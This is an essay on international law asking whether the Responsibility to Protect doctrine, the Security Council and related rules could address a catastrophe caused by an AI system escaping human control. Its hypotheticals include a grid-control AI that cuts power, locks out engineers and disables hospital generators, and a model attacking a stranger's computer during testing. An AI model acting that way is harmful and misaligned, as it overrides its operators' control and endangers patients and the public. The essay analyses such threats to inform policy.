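No government, UN body or scholar appears to have said whether the doctrine covers an AI catastrophe. Any answer is an inference from the definitions of the crimes and from what states did after Cyclone Nargis, and governments facing a real case might disagree with it.

People have written a fair amount about the doctrine and AI, but they treat AI as one of the tools people use to commit atrocities. In the General Assembly's debate of July 2026, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, South Korea asked the UN's atrocity prevention office for guidance on early warning of "technology-enabled atrocity risks". Four speakers, on behalf of 12 states, raised drones, autonomous weapons or other military uses of AI. António Guterres's report for that debate, the United Nations' *Sustained implementation of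 the responsibility to protect* (2026), lists AI among the technologies that increasingly feature in armed conflict. The Centre's *Evolving Technologies and Atrocity Prevention* (2026) describes digital technologies, including AI, as capable of both enabling atrocities and helping to prevent them.

Scholars have mostly done the same. D'Alessandra and Gildea (2023), in *Impact of technological advances on prevention of genocide efforts*, told two UN offices that a systematic assessment of technology and the doctrine was "currently lacking and urgently needed". Their own proposals were to add surveillance, deepfakes and online incitement to the UN's 2014 checklist of warning signs. *The responsibility to protect: a bibliography* (2024) has 121 pages, with less than one page on cyber issues and AI combined.

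The University of Ljubljana's *6th Biennial Responsibility to Protect in Theory and Practice Conference* (2023) lists a panel on the doctrine and AI, with talks on schools, online hate speech, humanitarian aid and the EU's AI law. Students there presented posters on whether natural disasters or ecocide, the mass destruction of nature, should trigger the doctrine. Nobody on the programme seems to have asked the same question about a disaster caused by an AI system.

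Lawyers who write about AI escaping human control have mostly started from other areas of law. In *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, Truby asks which existing rules and institutions could guide a global response. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the human right to life already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction.

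### Whether an AI system can be the perpetrator

Suppose an AI model attacks a stranger's computer during a test, even though, when asked separately, it answers that such an attack would be harmful. If a person did this, a prosecutor would say they knew the attack was harmful and went ahead anyway. But the people running the test may not have wanted any such attack.

Article 25 of the Rome Statute gives the International Criminal Court jurisdiction over "natural persons", which means human beings. The Nuremberg judges reasoned in 1946 that men, not abstract entities, commit international crimes. When states negotiated the Statute in 1998, France proposed letting the Court try companies too, but the final text left them out.

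An AI system is less like a human being than a company is, because a company has directors who can appear in court and money to pay a fine. Operators can delete or retrain a dangerous system without a trial.

The lack of a defendant does not by itself show there was no crime. The Court cannot try anyone who was under 18 at the time, yet a massacre by child soldiers is still an atrocity. The 2005 commitment also refers to crimes, not convictions. Arguably, people need protection from a massacre whoever or whatever carries it out.

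The definitions are hard to apply to an AI because they describe human minds and organisations. A killing is murder only if the killer had the necessary intent, and the Rome Statute also requires a state or organisational policy behind a crime against humanity. Under Article 22, judges must not extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Treating software as a murderer would be a very large extension, even though a prosecutor might offer a model's answers as proof that it knew what it was doing.

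Anand's *Of Code and Consequence* examines a related problem, how AI makes the Statute's ban on inciting genocide harder to enforce. If a chatbot produced calls for genocide that nobody had asked for, the prosecutor would have no one to charge with incitement.

Harm that no human intended can still be a crime in national law. Many countries punish a builder or doctor whose gross negligence kills someone. The four crimes have no real equivalent to this liability for negligence, because the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

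Article 28 comes closest to an exception, because a military commander can be guilty under it if he should have known that his forces were committing crimes. But it doesn't cover an AI system, because the forces themselves must have committed a crime, and an AI system cannot commit one. So if a system kills people, and no human meant it to or knew that it would, nobody has committed any of the four crimes, however many people die.

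### A blackout in four versions

Suppose a government uses an AI system to run the electricity grid in a region of two million people. One winter night the system disconnects the main substations, locks the engineers out, and disables the software that controls the hospitals' backup generators. About a thousand people in the region depend on dialysis, and most would die within two or three weeks without it.

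The deaths are the same on the first night in every version. The legal result depends on the government.

| Version | Perpetrator | Intent | Attack on civilians | Policy | Covered by the doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The government directed the system to do it | Officials who gave the order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (b) It lost control and accepts help | None | None | None | None | No |
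| (c) It lost control and refuses help for three weeks | Officials who refuse help | Probably | Disputed | Disputed | Arguable |
| (d) It knowingly ran a system likely to kill | Officials, perhaps developers | Under the older tribunals' law only | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

### Version (a): the government directed the system

Officials order the system to cut off the region's power, perhaps because its people have been protesting. The officials are the perpetrators, using the system as a weapon. They know that patients will die without power, which is enough for intent even if they only want to end the protests. Cutting off power to two million people is a widespread attack on civilians, and the order is good evidence of a policy.

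This would be murder as a crime against humanity. It could also be genocide if the government chose the region because of its ethnic group and meant to destroy that group. States would not need to change the doctrine, since the 2005 text does not mention weapons.

A vaguer order would be harder to judge. Suppose the officials only told the system to keep protesters at home, and it cut all power because it calculated that a total blackout was the surest way. Chin and colleagues point out that control depends on who holds it and at what level, and these officials controlled the system's aim but not its methods. They would be guilty of murder for the first night's deaths only if they had known what the order would lead to, but if they left the power off the next morning, they would be doing so with that knowledge.

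The main problem with version (a) is proving it, because the government could say that it had lost control. Guterres warned in the 2025 United Nations report that when nobody can tell who is responsible for deploying AI, accountability suffers and more people may be tempted to use it. He was writing about the battlefield, but a ministry that controls a power grid could use the same excuse.

Other governments would have to rely on circumstantial evidence. They could ask whether army bases and officials' homes kept their power, whether the blackout followed an ethnic or political boundary, and whether independent engineers may inspect the system's logs. A government that has really lost control will normally want someone to stop the system. A refusal of help would therefore be evidence for version (a), but far from conclusive, because governments also refuse help out of pride or secrecy. Ford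 thought that a reasonable basis for believing there was a crime should be enough to invoke the doctrine, so states would not have to wait for a trial.

### Version (b): the government accepts help

In this case, the system acts against everyone's wishes, and the government appeals for generators, doctors and engineers the same day. The government has committed none of the four crimes. Prosecutors might charge a careless contractor with manslaughter under national law, but the accident would not be an attack on civilians, even if it killed ten thousand people.

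The doctrine would also add very little, because other states could send help with the government's consent. If the blackout led to ethnic violence, the doctrine, including its duty of prevention, would apply to that violence in the usual way.

In version (b), the government might accept generators but insist on keeping the system running, because the rest of the country depends on it. From then on its officials would know what the system could do, so any further deaths would have to be judged under version (d).

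### Version (c): the government refuses help

On the second day, neighbouring states offer fuel, mobile hospitals and engineers who know how to isolate the system. The government refuses all of this help for three weeks, and by then most of the dialysis patients have died.

As with Nargis, nobody committed a crime by causing the original disaster, so the case depends on whether refusing help was itself a crime against humanity.

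Intent would be easier to prove than it was in Myanmar. Many survivors in the Irrawaddy delta could fish, gather coconuts or get rice from volunteers, so nobody could say which of them would die. Dialysis patients have no substitute for treatment, and hospitals have a list of them. A health minister who reads that list and still refuses generators knows that deaths are virtually certain, which is the International Criminal Court's standard for intent.

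The death toll would also be easier to establish, but still difficult. About 900 people in a region of this size would ordinarily die in three weeks. Investigators would have to separate those deaths from the ones the blackout caused, and the government controls the records. A thousand dialysis deaths would be within the range that earlier tribunals accepted for extermination. But the Rome Statute's reference to conditions "calculated" to destroy part of a population would still be an obstacle if the government accepted the deaths without intending them.

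The requirements of attack and policy would again be hard to meet. The government may be refusing foreign engineers because the army uses the same system and does not want outsiders to see it. Its policy would then be aimed at foreigners, much as Myanmar's visa rules were, and a strict judge could find that the government never directed an attack against the patients. The prosecution's case would be much stronger if police also stopped local charities from bringing in generators, because the need to keep the system secret could not explain that.

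A government could reasonably refuse some offers of help. Foreign engineers might want to connect their own AI systems to the damaged network, and a government that had just lost control of one system could sensibly object to another. Humanitarian aid offers a small precedent. According to an abstract by Maruša Tekavčič Veber in the University of Ljubljana collection, the World Food Programme suspended food aid in Yemen in 2019 because those in charge opposed its use of iris scans, fingerprints or facial recognition to identify recipients. She argues that the receiving state's clear consent matters more when aid is supported by AI. This is a good reason to let a government reject a particular tool, but it would not excuse refusing supplies such as diesel.

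If the blackout had also destroyed the government's ability to communicate, the government might be unable to answer the offers. Its silence would not be a refusal, so it could not be a crime. The 2001 ICISS report would have covered a state that was unable to act, but the 2005 text does not.

Version (c) is therefore arguable under the older tribunals' law but would probably fail the International Criminal Court's policy test, as the case against Myanmar's generals would have. States could disagree in good faith about whether the doctrine applies.

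### Version (d): the government knew the system was likely to kill

In this version the minister responsible for the grid switched the system on despite a warning from engineers that it could fail and kill people. If they put the chance at 60 percent, the minister knew that death was probable. That is indirect intent, which was enough for the older tribunals but is not enough for the International Criminal Court. If they put the chance at 5 percent, the minister was perhaps reckless in the everyday sense but lacked the necessary intent under either standard.

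In the Nargis case, the number of people at risk helped the prosecution, because a small risk to each of half a million people made some deaths almost certain. That reasoning fails for an AI system on which everyone depends. Suppose that a failure has a 5 percent chance of happening and would kill 10,000 of the two million residents. Each resident's risk of death is

0.05 × 10,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 1 in 4,000,

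and the expected number of deaths is 500. If each resident faced that risk independently, as people roughly do on the roads, the chance that nobody died would be effectively zero. But here everyone's risk comes from the same failure, so there is a 95 percent chance that it kills nobody.

The minister could truthfully say that the most likely result was no deaths, even though the decision would kill 500 people on average. A test of virtual certainty therefore excuses anyone who takes a small chance of an enormous loss, which is the kind of gamble that many people fear most from advanced AI.

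The other elements are even harder to prove. The minister wanted a cheaper or more reliable grid. Running a grid is not an attack on the people it serves, and the policy was to supply electricity. A prosecutor would have a better case if the government had tested the system in a minority's region because it cared less about deaths there, or had kept it running after it began to kill. Without facts like these, the decision in version (d) is terrible but falls outside the four crimes.

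### Recklessness by developers

Private companies build many of the most capable systems, so the people who knew of the danger might work for a company rather than the government. The doctrine could still cover such a case. Paragraph 139 concerns national authorities that are manifestly failing to protect their population from the four crimes, and they can fail by letting somebody else commit them. If a terrorist group used an AI system to shut down a country's hospitals, and the government could have stopped it but did nothing, the doctrine could apply.

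A company is a less likely perpetrator. Under the Rome Statute, the policy behind an attack can come from an "organisation". In a 2010 decision on Kenya, a majority of the judges held that the organisation need not resemble a state if it is able to commit such an attack, though one judge disagreed. A large AI company might meet the majority's test. But a company that releases a dangerous product to beat its competitors has a policy of making money rather than attacking civilians, so its managers would be in much the same legal position as the minister.

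A developer who knowingly supplies the system for version (a) is more likely to be criminally liable. The older tribunals generally treated people as accomplices if they knew their help would assist a crime. The Rome Statute is again stricter and requires that they helped "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, so a seller who knew the plan but cared only about the contract might escape liability. Andras Hars spoke at the Ljubljana conference about a similar question, whether the Court could hold platform providers responsible for aiding mass atrocities.

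Warning signs during testing would weaken the excuse that nobody could have foreseen a failure. A developer whose model had attacked a stranger's computer would know that such attacks were possible. But criminal intent requires at least knowing that a model will probably kill people, and knowing that it could attack a computer falls far short of that.

D'Alessandra and Gildea explain that a state's duty to prevent atrocities begins when it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk that someone will commit them. How much the state must do depends on its capacity. A government that discovered a company was selling the system for version (a) would have to try to stop the sale. The duty would not require it to prevent an accident, because the duty covers only the risk of atrocities.

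The planned convention on crimes against humanity might apply to companies. Under the International Law Commission's draft, states would establish the liability of "legal persons" where appropriate, subject to their national law. A prosecutor would still have to prove the attack and the policy, so corporate liability would help with version (a) but hardly with version (d).

### The case for widening the doctrine to AI

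States could add AI catastrophes to the four crimes so that the doctrine would cover all four versions. One reason to do so is Axworthy's argument that the cause of death makes no moral difference. A dialysis patient whom the government leaves without power for three weeks will die whether a general ordered the blackout or an AI caused it.

This argument applies equally to cyclones, epidemics and famines, which states declined to add to the doctrine. Anyone who wants to add only AI would need to explain why it should be treated differently.

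An AI catastrophe, unlike a storm, is human-made, because people choose to build the system and connect it to services such as hospitals. Other governments can therefore press for tests before the system goes into use, or threaten the people responsible with sanctions if they ignore a warning. Edward Luck wanted the doctrine to be coherent, and an AI catastrophe fits better than a cyclone in a list of harms that people can be deterred from causing.

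Early warning might also work for AI. The United Nations report of 2026 compares early warning of atrocities to public health programmes, which have achieved concrete results by watching for risks and acting before they grow. Inspectors could presumably watch for dangerous AI systems similarly, although people skilled at recognising hate speech may not be skilled at testing software.

But states already knew about human-made disasters when they agreed the list of four crimes in 2005, and they did not include them. A gas leak from a pesticide plant at Bhopal, in India, killed thousands of people in 1984. After the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, the Soviet government at first concealed the accident while radioactive dust blew across Europe. Ban Ki-moon's 2009 report also excluded climate change, which people cause. States were separating crimes from all other harms, whether natural or human-made.

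An exception for human-made harm would be hard to confine to AI because it would also cover dam collapses and accidents at badly run chemical plants. Negotiators could write a clause that named only AI, but it would look arbitrary to a government that had lost a city to a dam collapse.

### Abuse and dilution

The fears that prevailed in 2008 would be stronger for AI. Many governments suspected the French of wanting a pretext, even though nobody stood to gain much by delivering rice to the Irrawaddy delta. An AI clause could let governments demand access to a rival's most valuable technology, or demand its destruction, in the name of protecting the rival's own people.

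Outsiders would also find it hard to check the claim. Satellites can show a flooded delta, but the operator may be the only one with the logs needed to tell whether anyone still controls an AI system. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. A government that remembered this would be very unlikely to accept foreign intelligence agencies' word that its AI systems were out of control.

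Such a clause would also be applied unevenly. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading systems, and both countries have a Security Council veto, so the clause would matter mainly to states that use other countries' AI and have the least influence over how it is built. In the July 2026 debate, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, 20 speakers representing 68 states raised the situation in Gaza and the Occupied Palestinian Territory while complaining of double standards. They would probably see an AI clause as another double standard.

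The risk of dilution is harder to judge. In 2026 only 50 states spoke, on behalf of 89 countries, whereas the speakers in 2009 represented 180 states. A routine annual meeting attracts less interest than the first debate, but the figures don't show a consensus strong enough to support a much wider commitment. If governments reopened the list to add AI, some would use the opportunity to weaken the commitment on genocide.

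Supporters could reply that these fears are mostly about the use of force. A clause limited to warnings, inspections by consent and offers of help would be much less open to abuse. But it would do little in version (c), where the government is already refusing help.

Some people who want to allow force against dangerous AI have proposed separate rules for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would permit "Protective Actions", including limited military intervention, as a last resort against states developing AI far more capable than people. The force would have to stop once the threat was gone, and the parties would review each action for abuse. A treaty like this can define the danger and set out when force must end, which adding two words to the 2005 text could not do. But it is meant to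 prevent a system from being built, so it would not bring doctors to the people in the blackout.

The case for adding AI catastrophes to the list is weak on the whole. The doctrine already covers version (a), and coercion is unnecessary in version (b). Version (c) does expose a gap, but it has little to do with AI. It is legally unclear whether a government that knowingly keeps help from its own dying people is attacking them.

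States could settle that in the convention on crimes against humanity, for instance by stating that such a refusal can be an attack whatever caused the emergency. The 2005 text names the crimes without defining them, so governments could rely on the clearer definition without reopening the list. This would help survivors of a cyclone as much as survivors of a blackout. In July 2026, twelve speakers representing 72 states and the EU stressed the importance of the negotiations on the convention. Governments that want to keep the right to refuse aid would resist such a provision, as they are resisting the rule on arbitrary refusal in the disaster treaty.

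Version (d) would need a new crime with a lower standard of intent. The closest model is ecocide, which a panel of lawyers in 2021 proposed defining as unlawful or wanton acts committed with knowledge of a "substantial likelihood" of severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. A similar crime of running a dangerous AI system would probably cover a minister whose engineers had estimated a 60 percent chance of a deadly failure. If they had estimated 5 percent, the judges would have to decide whether the number of people who would die could make that likelihood substantial.

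## How states could respond to an AI catastrophe without the doctrine

If a government let its dialysis patients die during a blackout rather than admit foreign engineers, other states could argue for months over whether it had committed a crime against humanity. The Security Council could act without settling that argument, because it only has to find a threat to the peace, as it has done in several humanitarian emergencies.

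### What the Council has treated as a threat

| Case | What the Council found | What it authorised | Consent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, Resolution 794, December 1992 | A threat from the scale of the suffering and the obstruction of aid | Force to secure relief | No government to ask | Ten months after its first resolution on the crisis |
| Rwanda, Resolution 929, June 1994 | A threat to the region from the humanitarian crisis | A French-led force for two months | From the government, not the rebels | Eleven weeks after the genocide began |
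| Syria, Resolution 2165, July 2014 | A threat to the region from the humanitarian situation | UN aid through four border crossings | None; notice only | Almost five months after it first demanded access |
| Ebola, Resolution 2177, September 2014 | A threat from the extent of the outbreak | Nothing coercive | The affected states asked for help | Six months after the first reports |
| Climate draft, December 2021 | Nothing, because Russia vetoed it | Nothing | Not at issue | Not applicable |

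Somalia is the closest precedent for what Kouchner wanted for Myanmar. By late 1992 the country had been without a working government for almost two years, and militias were looting food meant for famine victims. The Council found that "the magnitude of the human tragedy" was a threat to the peace, and an American-led force then got food to the victims. But members were careful to call the situation unique, and Somalia had no government that could refuse the intervention. The UN mission that followed went badly. Militiamen killed 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu in October 1993, and the United States withdrew.

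Rwanda's government agreed to the French operation while organising the genocide, but the rebels fighting the government objected. Five Security Council members abstained from the vote to authorise the operation. Most of the victims were dead by the time the troops arrived.

The Ebola resolution is the best precedent for treating an accident as a threat to the peace. West Africa's epidemic had no perpetrator and was not part of a war, yet the Council unanimously found that its "unprecedented extent" threatened international peace. About 130 states sponsored the resolution. But the Council did not mention Chapter VII in it, and mostly asked other countries to send doctors and keep their borders open. Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea had already asked for help.

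The closest case to a blackout in which the government turns help away is Syria, where the Council overrode a government that was refusing aid. The Council reminded members that Article 25 obliged them to comply with its decisions. But the UN's trucks mostly entered areas that the government had already lost, so they did not have to get past its army. In the blackout, the government would still hold every airport and border post. The aid deliveries also depended on Russia, which forced the Council to cut the border crossings to one by July 2020 and vetoed the last renewal in 2023.

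The Council did not override a government's peacetime refusal of help in any of these cases. A lawyer could cite the Ebola case for the finding and the Syria case for the measure, and the Charter would allow the Council to combine them. Doing so would still be a new step, and governments that want to keep the right to refuse aid would recognize it as one.

The Council might also want to stop the system itself, and it has better precedents for that than for relief. In 2001 it ordered all states to freeze terrorists' assets, and in 2004 it ordered them to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from armed groups. It could similarly order every state to find and shut down copies of a dangerous AI system. Each government would act on its own territory, so the Council would not have to send anyone across a border.

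It is hard to predict whether members would make the necessary finding. *Aware but Unwired*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, calls the implications of AI for findings under Article 39 "underdeveloped". It explains that the Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors and attributable conduct, and a system that nobody controls involves neither. An outbreak of disease involves neither as well, but the Council still found one to be a threat to peace in 2014.

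### Whether crossing borders makes a difference

In 2008 China, Russia and South Africa objected that Nargis did not threaten international peace. An AI catastrophe could be harder to dismiss as a country's own affair. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned the Security Council in September 2026 about AI that works independently of human control, a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). If copies of a system were running on servers in six countries, or a failure spread through a shared power grid, the 2008 objection would not apply.

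The Security Council's power to act on a threat to the peace would apply to a blackout confined to one region. The deaths of dialysis patients in one province would be as much an internal matter as the suffering of survivors in the Irrawaddy delta was, even if the AI system that caused them was a global technology. The law does not require harm abroad in either case. In 1992 the Council based its finding of such a threat in Somalia on suffering inside the country, although refugees were also crossing the borders.

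Harm across borders is not enough to get a resolution through the Security Council either. Climate change plainly causes such harm, but a modest 2021 draft on it from Ireland and Niger failed. The draft mainly asked the UN to build climate risks into its work on preventing conflict. It had 113 sponsors and 12 votes in favor, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against it, and China abstained. India argued that climate change belonged in the UN climate talks, where every state has a say. A government that opposed Council action on AI could make the same argument about the UN's new forums on AI.

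Cross-border harm would therefore remove one objection and give neighbouring states a direct stake in the outcome, which they lacked in 2008. But the more countries a system runs in, the more governments have to cooperate to stop it, and the more likely it is that one of them has a veto.

### The duty to accept disaster aid

The draft disaster treaty defines a disaster without regard to its cause, so it would probably cover the blackout, though perhaps not a stock market crash caused by an AI system. If negotiators keep the ban on arbitrarily refusing aid, a government that turned away generators while its patients were dying would be violating the treaty.

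The ban fits less well if the system is in one country and the victims are in another. Only the "affected State" has a duty to accept help, which the draft defines as the state where the disaster takes place. Suppose servers in country A run a system that cuts off hospitals in country B. Country B must not arbitrarily refuse doctors, but country A can refuse to let foreign engineers near the servers without breaking this rule, because the disaster did not take place there. Negotiators wrote the draft with floods and earthquakes in mind, where help is needed in the same place as the damage.

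Even in a single country, it is unclear whether the duty to accept relief includes a duty to accept a shutdown. Under the draft, assistance includes services, so isolating a faulty system could qualify. But a government might reasonably refuse if the rest of its grid depended on that system.

### The duty to prevent threats to life

Druzin and colleagues propose a duty that applies before anything goes wrong. They start from the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law and holds that when harm may be serious or irreversible, states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay preventive measures. They argue that this is now a general principle of international law, and they combine it with the right to life, which they read as obliging governments to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that states are obliged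 to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even though nobody can say how likely that is.

This argument could cover the minister who ran a 5 percent risk of a deadly grid failure. Criminal law would excuse that minister, but a precautionary duty can apply even when disaster is unlikely. The article is about extinction, so its argument has to be extended to cover a power grid, but the part about the right to life extends fairly easily.

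Its legal basis is less secure. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle, and the United States has long declined to treat it as binding customary law. China has signed but not ratified the main treaty on the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the United States maintains that its obligations under the treaty extend only to people on its own territory. The two countries with most of the leading developers could therefore both deny that the treaty obliges them to protect foreigners from their AI systems.

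States have accepted a more limited, voluntary rule that they should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology, as Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) explains. The rule applies more clearly to a government that shelters a hacking group than to one whose power company has lost control of its software, because an accident may not be a wrongful act by anyone.

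The Corfu Channel case gives a firmer duty to warn. In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Albanian waters of the channel. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and was responsible for failing to warn the ships. By the same reasoning, a government that knows a dangerous AI system is spreading from its territory should warn the countries in its path.

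The Court also ruled against Britain, because the Royal Navy had swept the channel for mines after the explosions without Albania's consent. The judges held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, although Albania had broken the law first. The main weakness of preventive duties as an answer to a catastrophe is that a state's failure to regulate or warn may oblige it to pay compensation but does not entitle other states to come in and switch off the AI system.

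### Self-defence where a state is unwilling or unable

States can use force in self-defence without a vote in the Council. Some governments claim that this right extends to attacks by armed groups based in another country, if that country is unwilling or unable to stop them. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, traces the claim through several cases, including Turkey's operations in northern Iraq in the 1990s and the American raid on Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. She expects armed groups to use AI as a weapon and asks what would then happen to the countries they operate from.

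Terranova worries about poor countries. A state's lack of resources to deal with an armed group can count as evidence that it is "unable" to act, and few governments have the means to defend against attacks that use AI. Under the existing test, a powerful state could therefore claim a right to strike almost any poor country from which someone had launched such an attack. She would prefer to drop the word "unable", so that force would be lawful only against the territory of a state that was unwilling to act.

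A government that cannot stop an attack but wants it to end can invite other states to intervene, and those states then don't need a right of self-defence. The difficult case is when the attack has cut the government off from the outside world, so that it can neither act nor reply to other states.

The argument applies only to deliberate attacks, and Terranova does not claim otherwise. It is much harder to apply to loss of control. An AI system is not an armed group. When the International Court of Justice examined American claims of self-defence against Iran in 2003, it asked whether Iran had aimed its mines and missiles at the United States. A system that shuts down a neighbouring country's hospitals because of a fault has not been aimed at anyone. Some lawyers would call the result an armed attack because people died, but a state that bombed a data centre on that basis would be extending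 a rule that many governments already reject.

Another problem with self-defence is that it allows a state to stop an attack on itself but gives no one a right to deliver diesel for another country's patients. It does not apply in the blackout, because all the victims live under the government that is refusing help.

Necessity is a better argument for a state facing a runaway system. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state may break an obligation to another state if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously harm an essential interest of that other state. The usual example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off its oil, and nobody protested.

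Necessity does not excuse force against another state's territory, but it might excuse breaking into a foreign computer to disable a program that was attacking hospitals at home. That would depend on whether lawyers regarded the intrusion as force. It would also depend on what else the program was running, because disabling it could cause a second catastrophe if it kept another country's power grid working.

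### The veto

If a catastrophe began in the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based, the Council could not order a shutdown against the government's wishes. The other grounds would hardly help. No court could enforce a duty to accept aid, a breach of a preventive duty leads at most to claims for compensation, and a government is unlikely to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons.

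The result may be different for a smaller country that uses an American or Chinese system. The Council could probably authorise relief for its people, since neither power would have much reason to object. But the developer's home country could still veto a measure that extended to the developer's servers.

The veto would matter most if the developer's government insisted that nothing was wrong, and least if everyone agreed that a system was out of control, because Washington and Beijing would then want it stopped too. Security Council Report found that divisions among members, particularly the permanent five, had already limited what the Council could agree on technology. The September 2026 meeting on AI, which France convened, gave little sign of change. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told members that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global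 governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

When a veto blocks the Security Council, the General Assembly can meet in emergency session within a day, but it can only recommend action, and that takes a two-thirds majority. On 25 November 2026, one of the Assembly's committees approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). That was 58 percent of the votes cast, short of two-thirds, even though the draft was non-binding. Governments would presumably vote differently if people were dying, but that is not assured.

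### Speed

Three weeks passed after Nargis struck before Than Shwe agreed to admit foreign aid workers. In the blackout scenario, most of the dialysis patients would be dead by then. If an AI system were copying itself from one network to another, states might have only hours to respond.

The Security Council can act quickly. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened and the attacks of 11 September 2001 the next day. In both cases members agreed at once about what had occurred, which they probably would not do after an AI catastrophe. Investigators of cyberattacks have to assemble evidence from several countries, as Security Council Report explains, and they may not learn who ordered an operation even when they trace it to a particular device. Investigators of an AI catastrophe would also have to work out whether anyone had ordered it.

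Officials also have limited attention. Nargis was a single storm whose cause nobody disputed, yet Junk notes that it occupied the UN's leadership for about two months.

Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026) reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador, told the Council on 24 November 2026 that technology had greatly shortened the time between receiving information and acting on it, and that the more urgent a situation was, the more room states should leave for diplomacy. This is good advice for a government that is thinking of bombing a data centre because of an intelligence report, but bad advice about sending generators and doctors, which do little harm if the alarm turns out to be false. States could agree in advance to let relief in at once while they argue about the shutdown.

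### What states proposed in 2026

The debate of 24 November was about resolving conflicts during rapid technological change, and the reported speeches contain almost nothing about emergencies. António Guterres called for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and shared ways to evaluate their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He told members they had a "special duty" to keep competition over technology from destabilising the peace. He singled out the dangers of AI in warfare, the spread of falsehoods and an uncontrolled race between companies and countries. His reported remarks include no proposal for what the Council should do if a system escaped control or a government refused help.

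Fu wanted AI kept under human control and opposed using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their affairs, a view close to China's position on disaster aid. In remarks reported in Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026), India's ambassador spoke of AI as a way for the UN to anticipate crises, not as a possible cause of them.

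In March, Security Council Report recommended an informal expert group on technology. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), such a group first met on 18 November, before the debate. The group cannot order anything, but Council members who already had a common source of technical advice might agree sooner on what had happened in an AI catastrophe.

Through the proposed Manchester Compact, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on four guardrails. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the first is that people can tell when AI "is going wrong and step in", and the second includes developers reporting incidents quickly. Burnham seems to have meant that people should be able to stop their own systems. The announcement does not cover intervention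 on another state's territory or what a government must accept when it cannot cope.

States went further for nuclear power. Five months after Chernobyl, they adopted a treaty that obliges a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation could reach them. The nearest equivalent for AI is an agreement that the United States and China made in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported the agreement and plans for talks in November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its models. The channel could save days if both governments used it honestly, and they are the two whose vetoes matter most. But by mid-November neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a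 warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).
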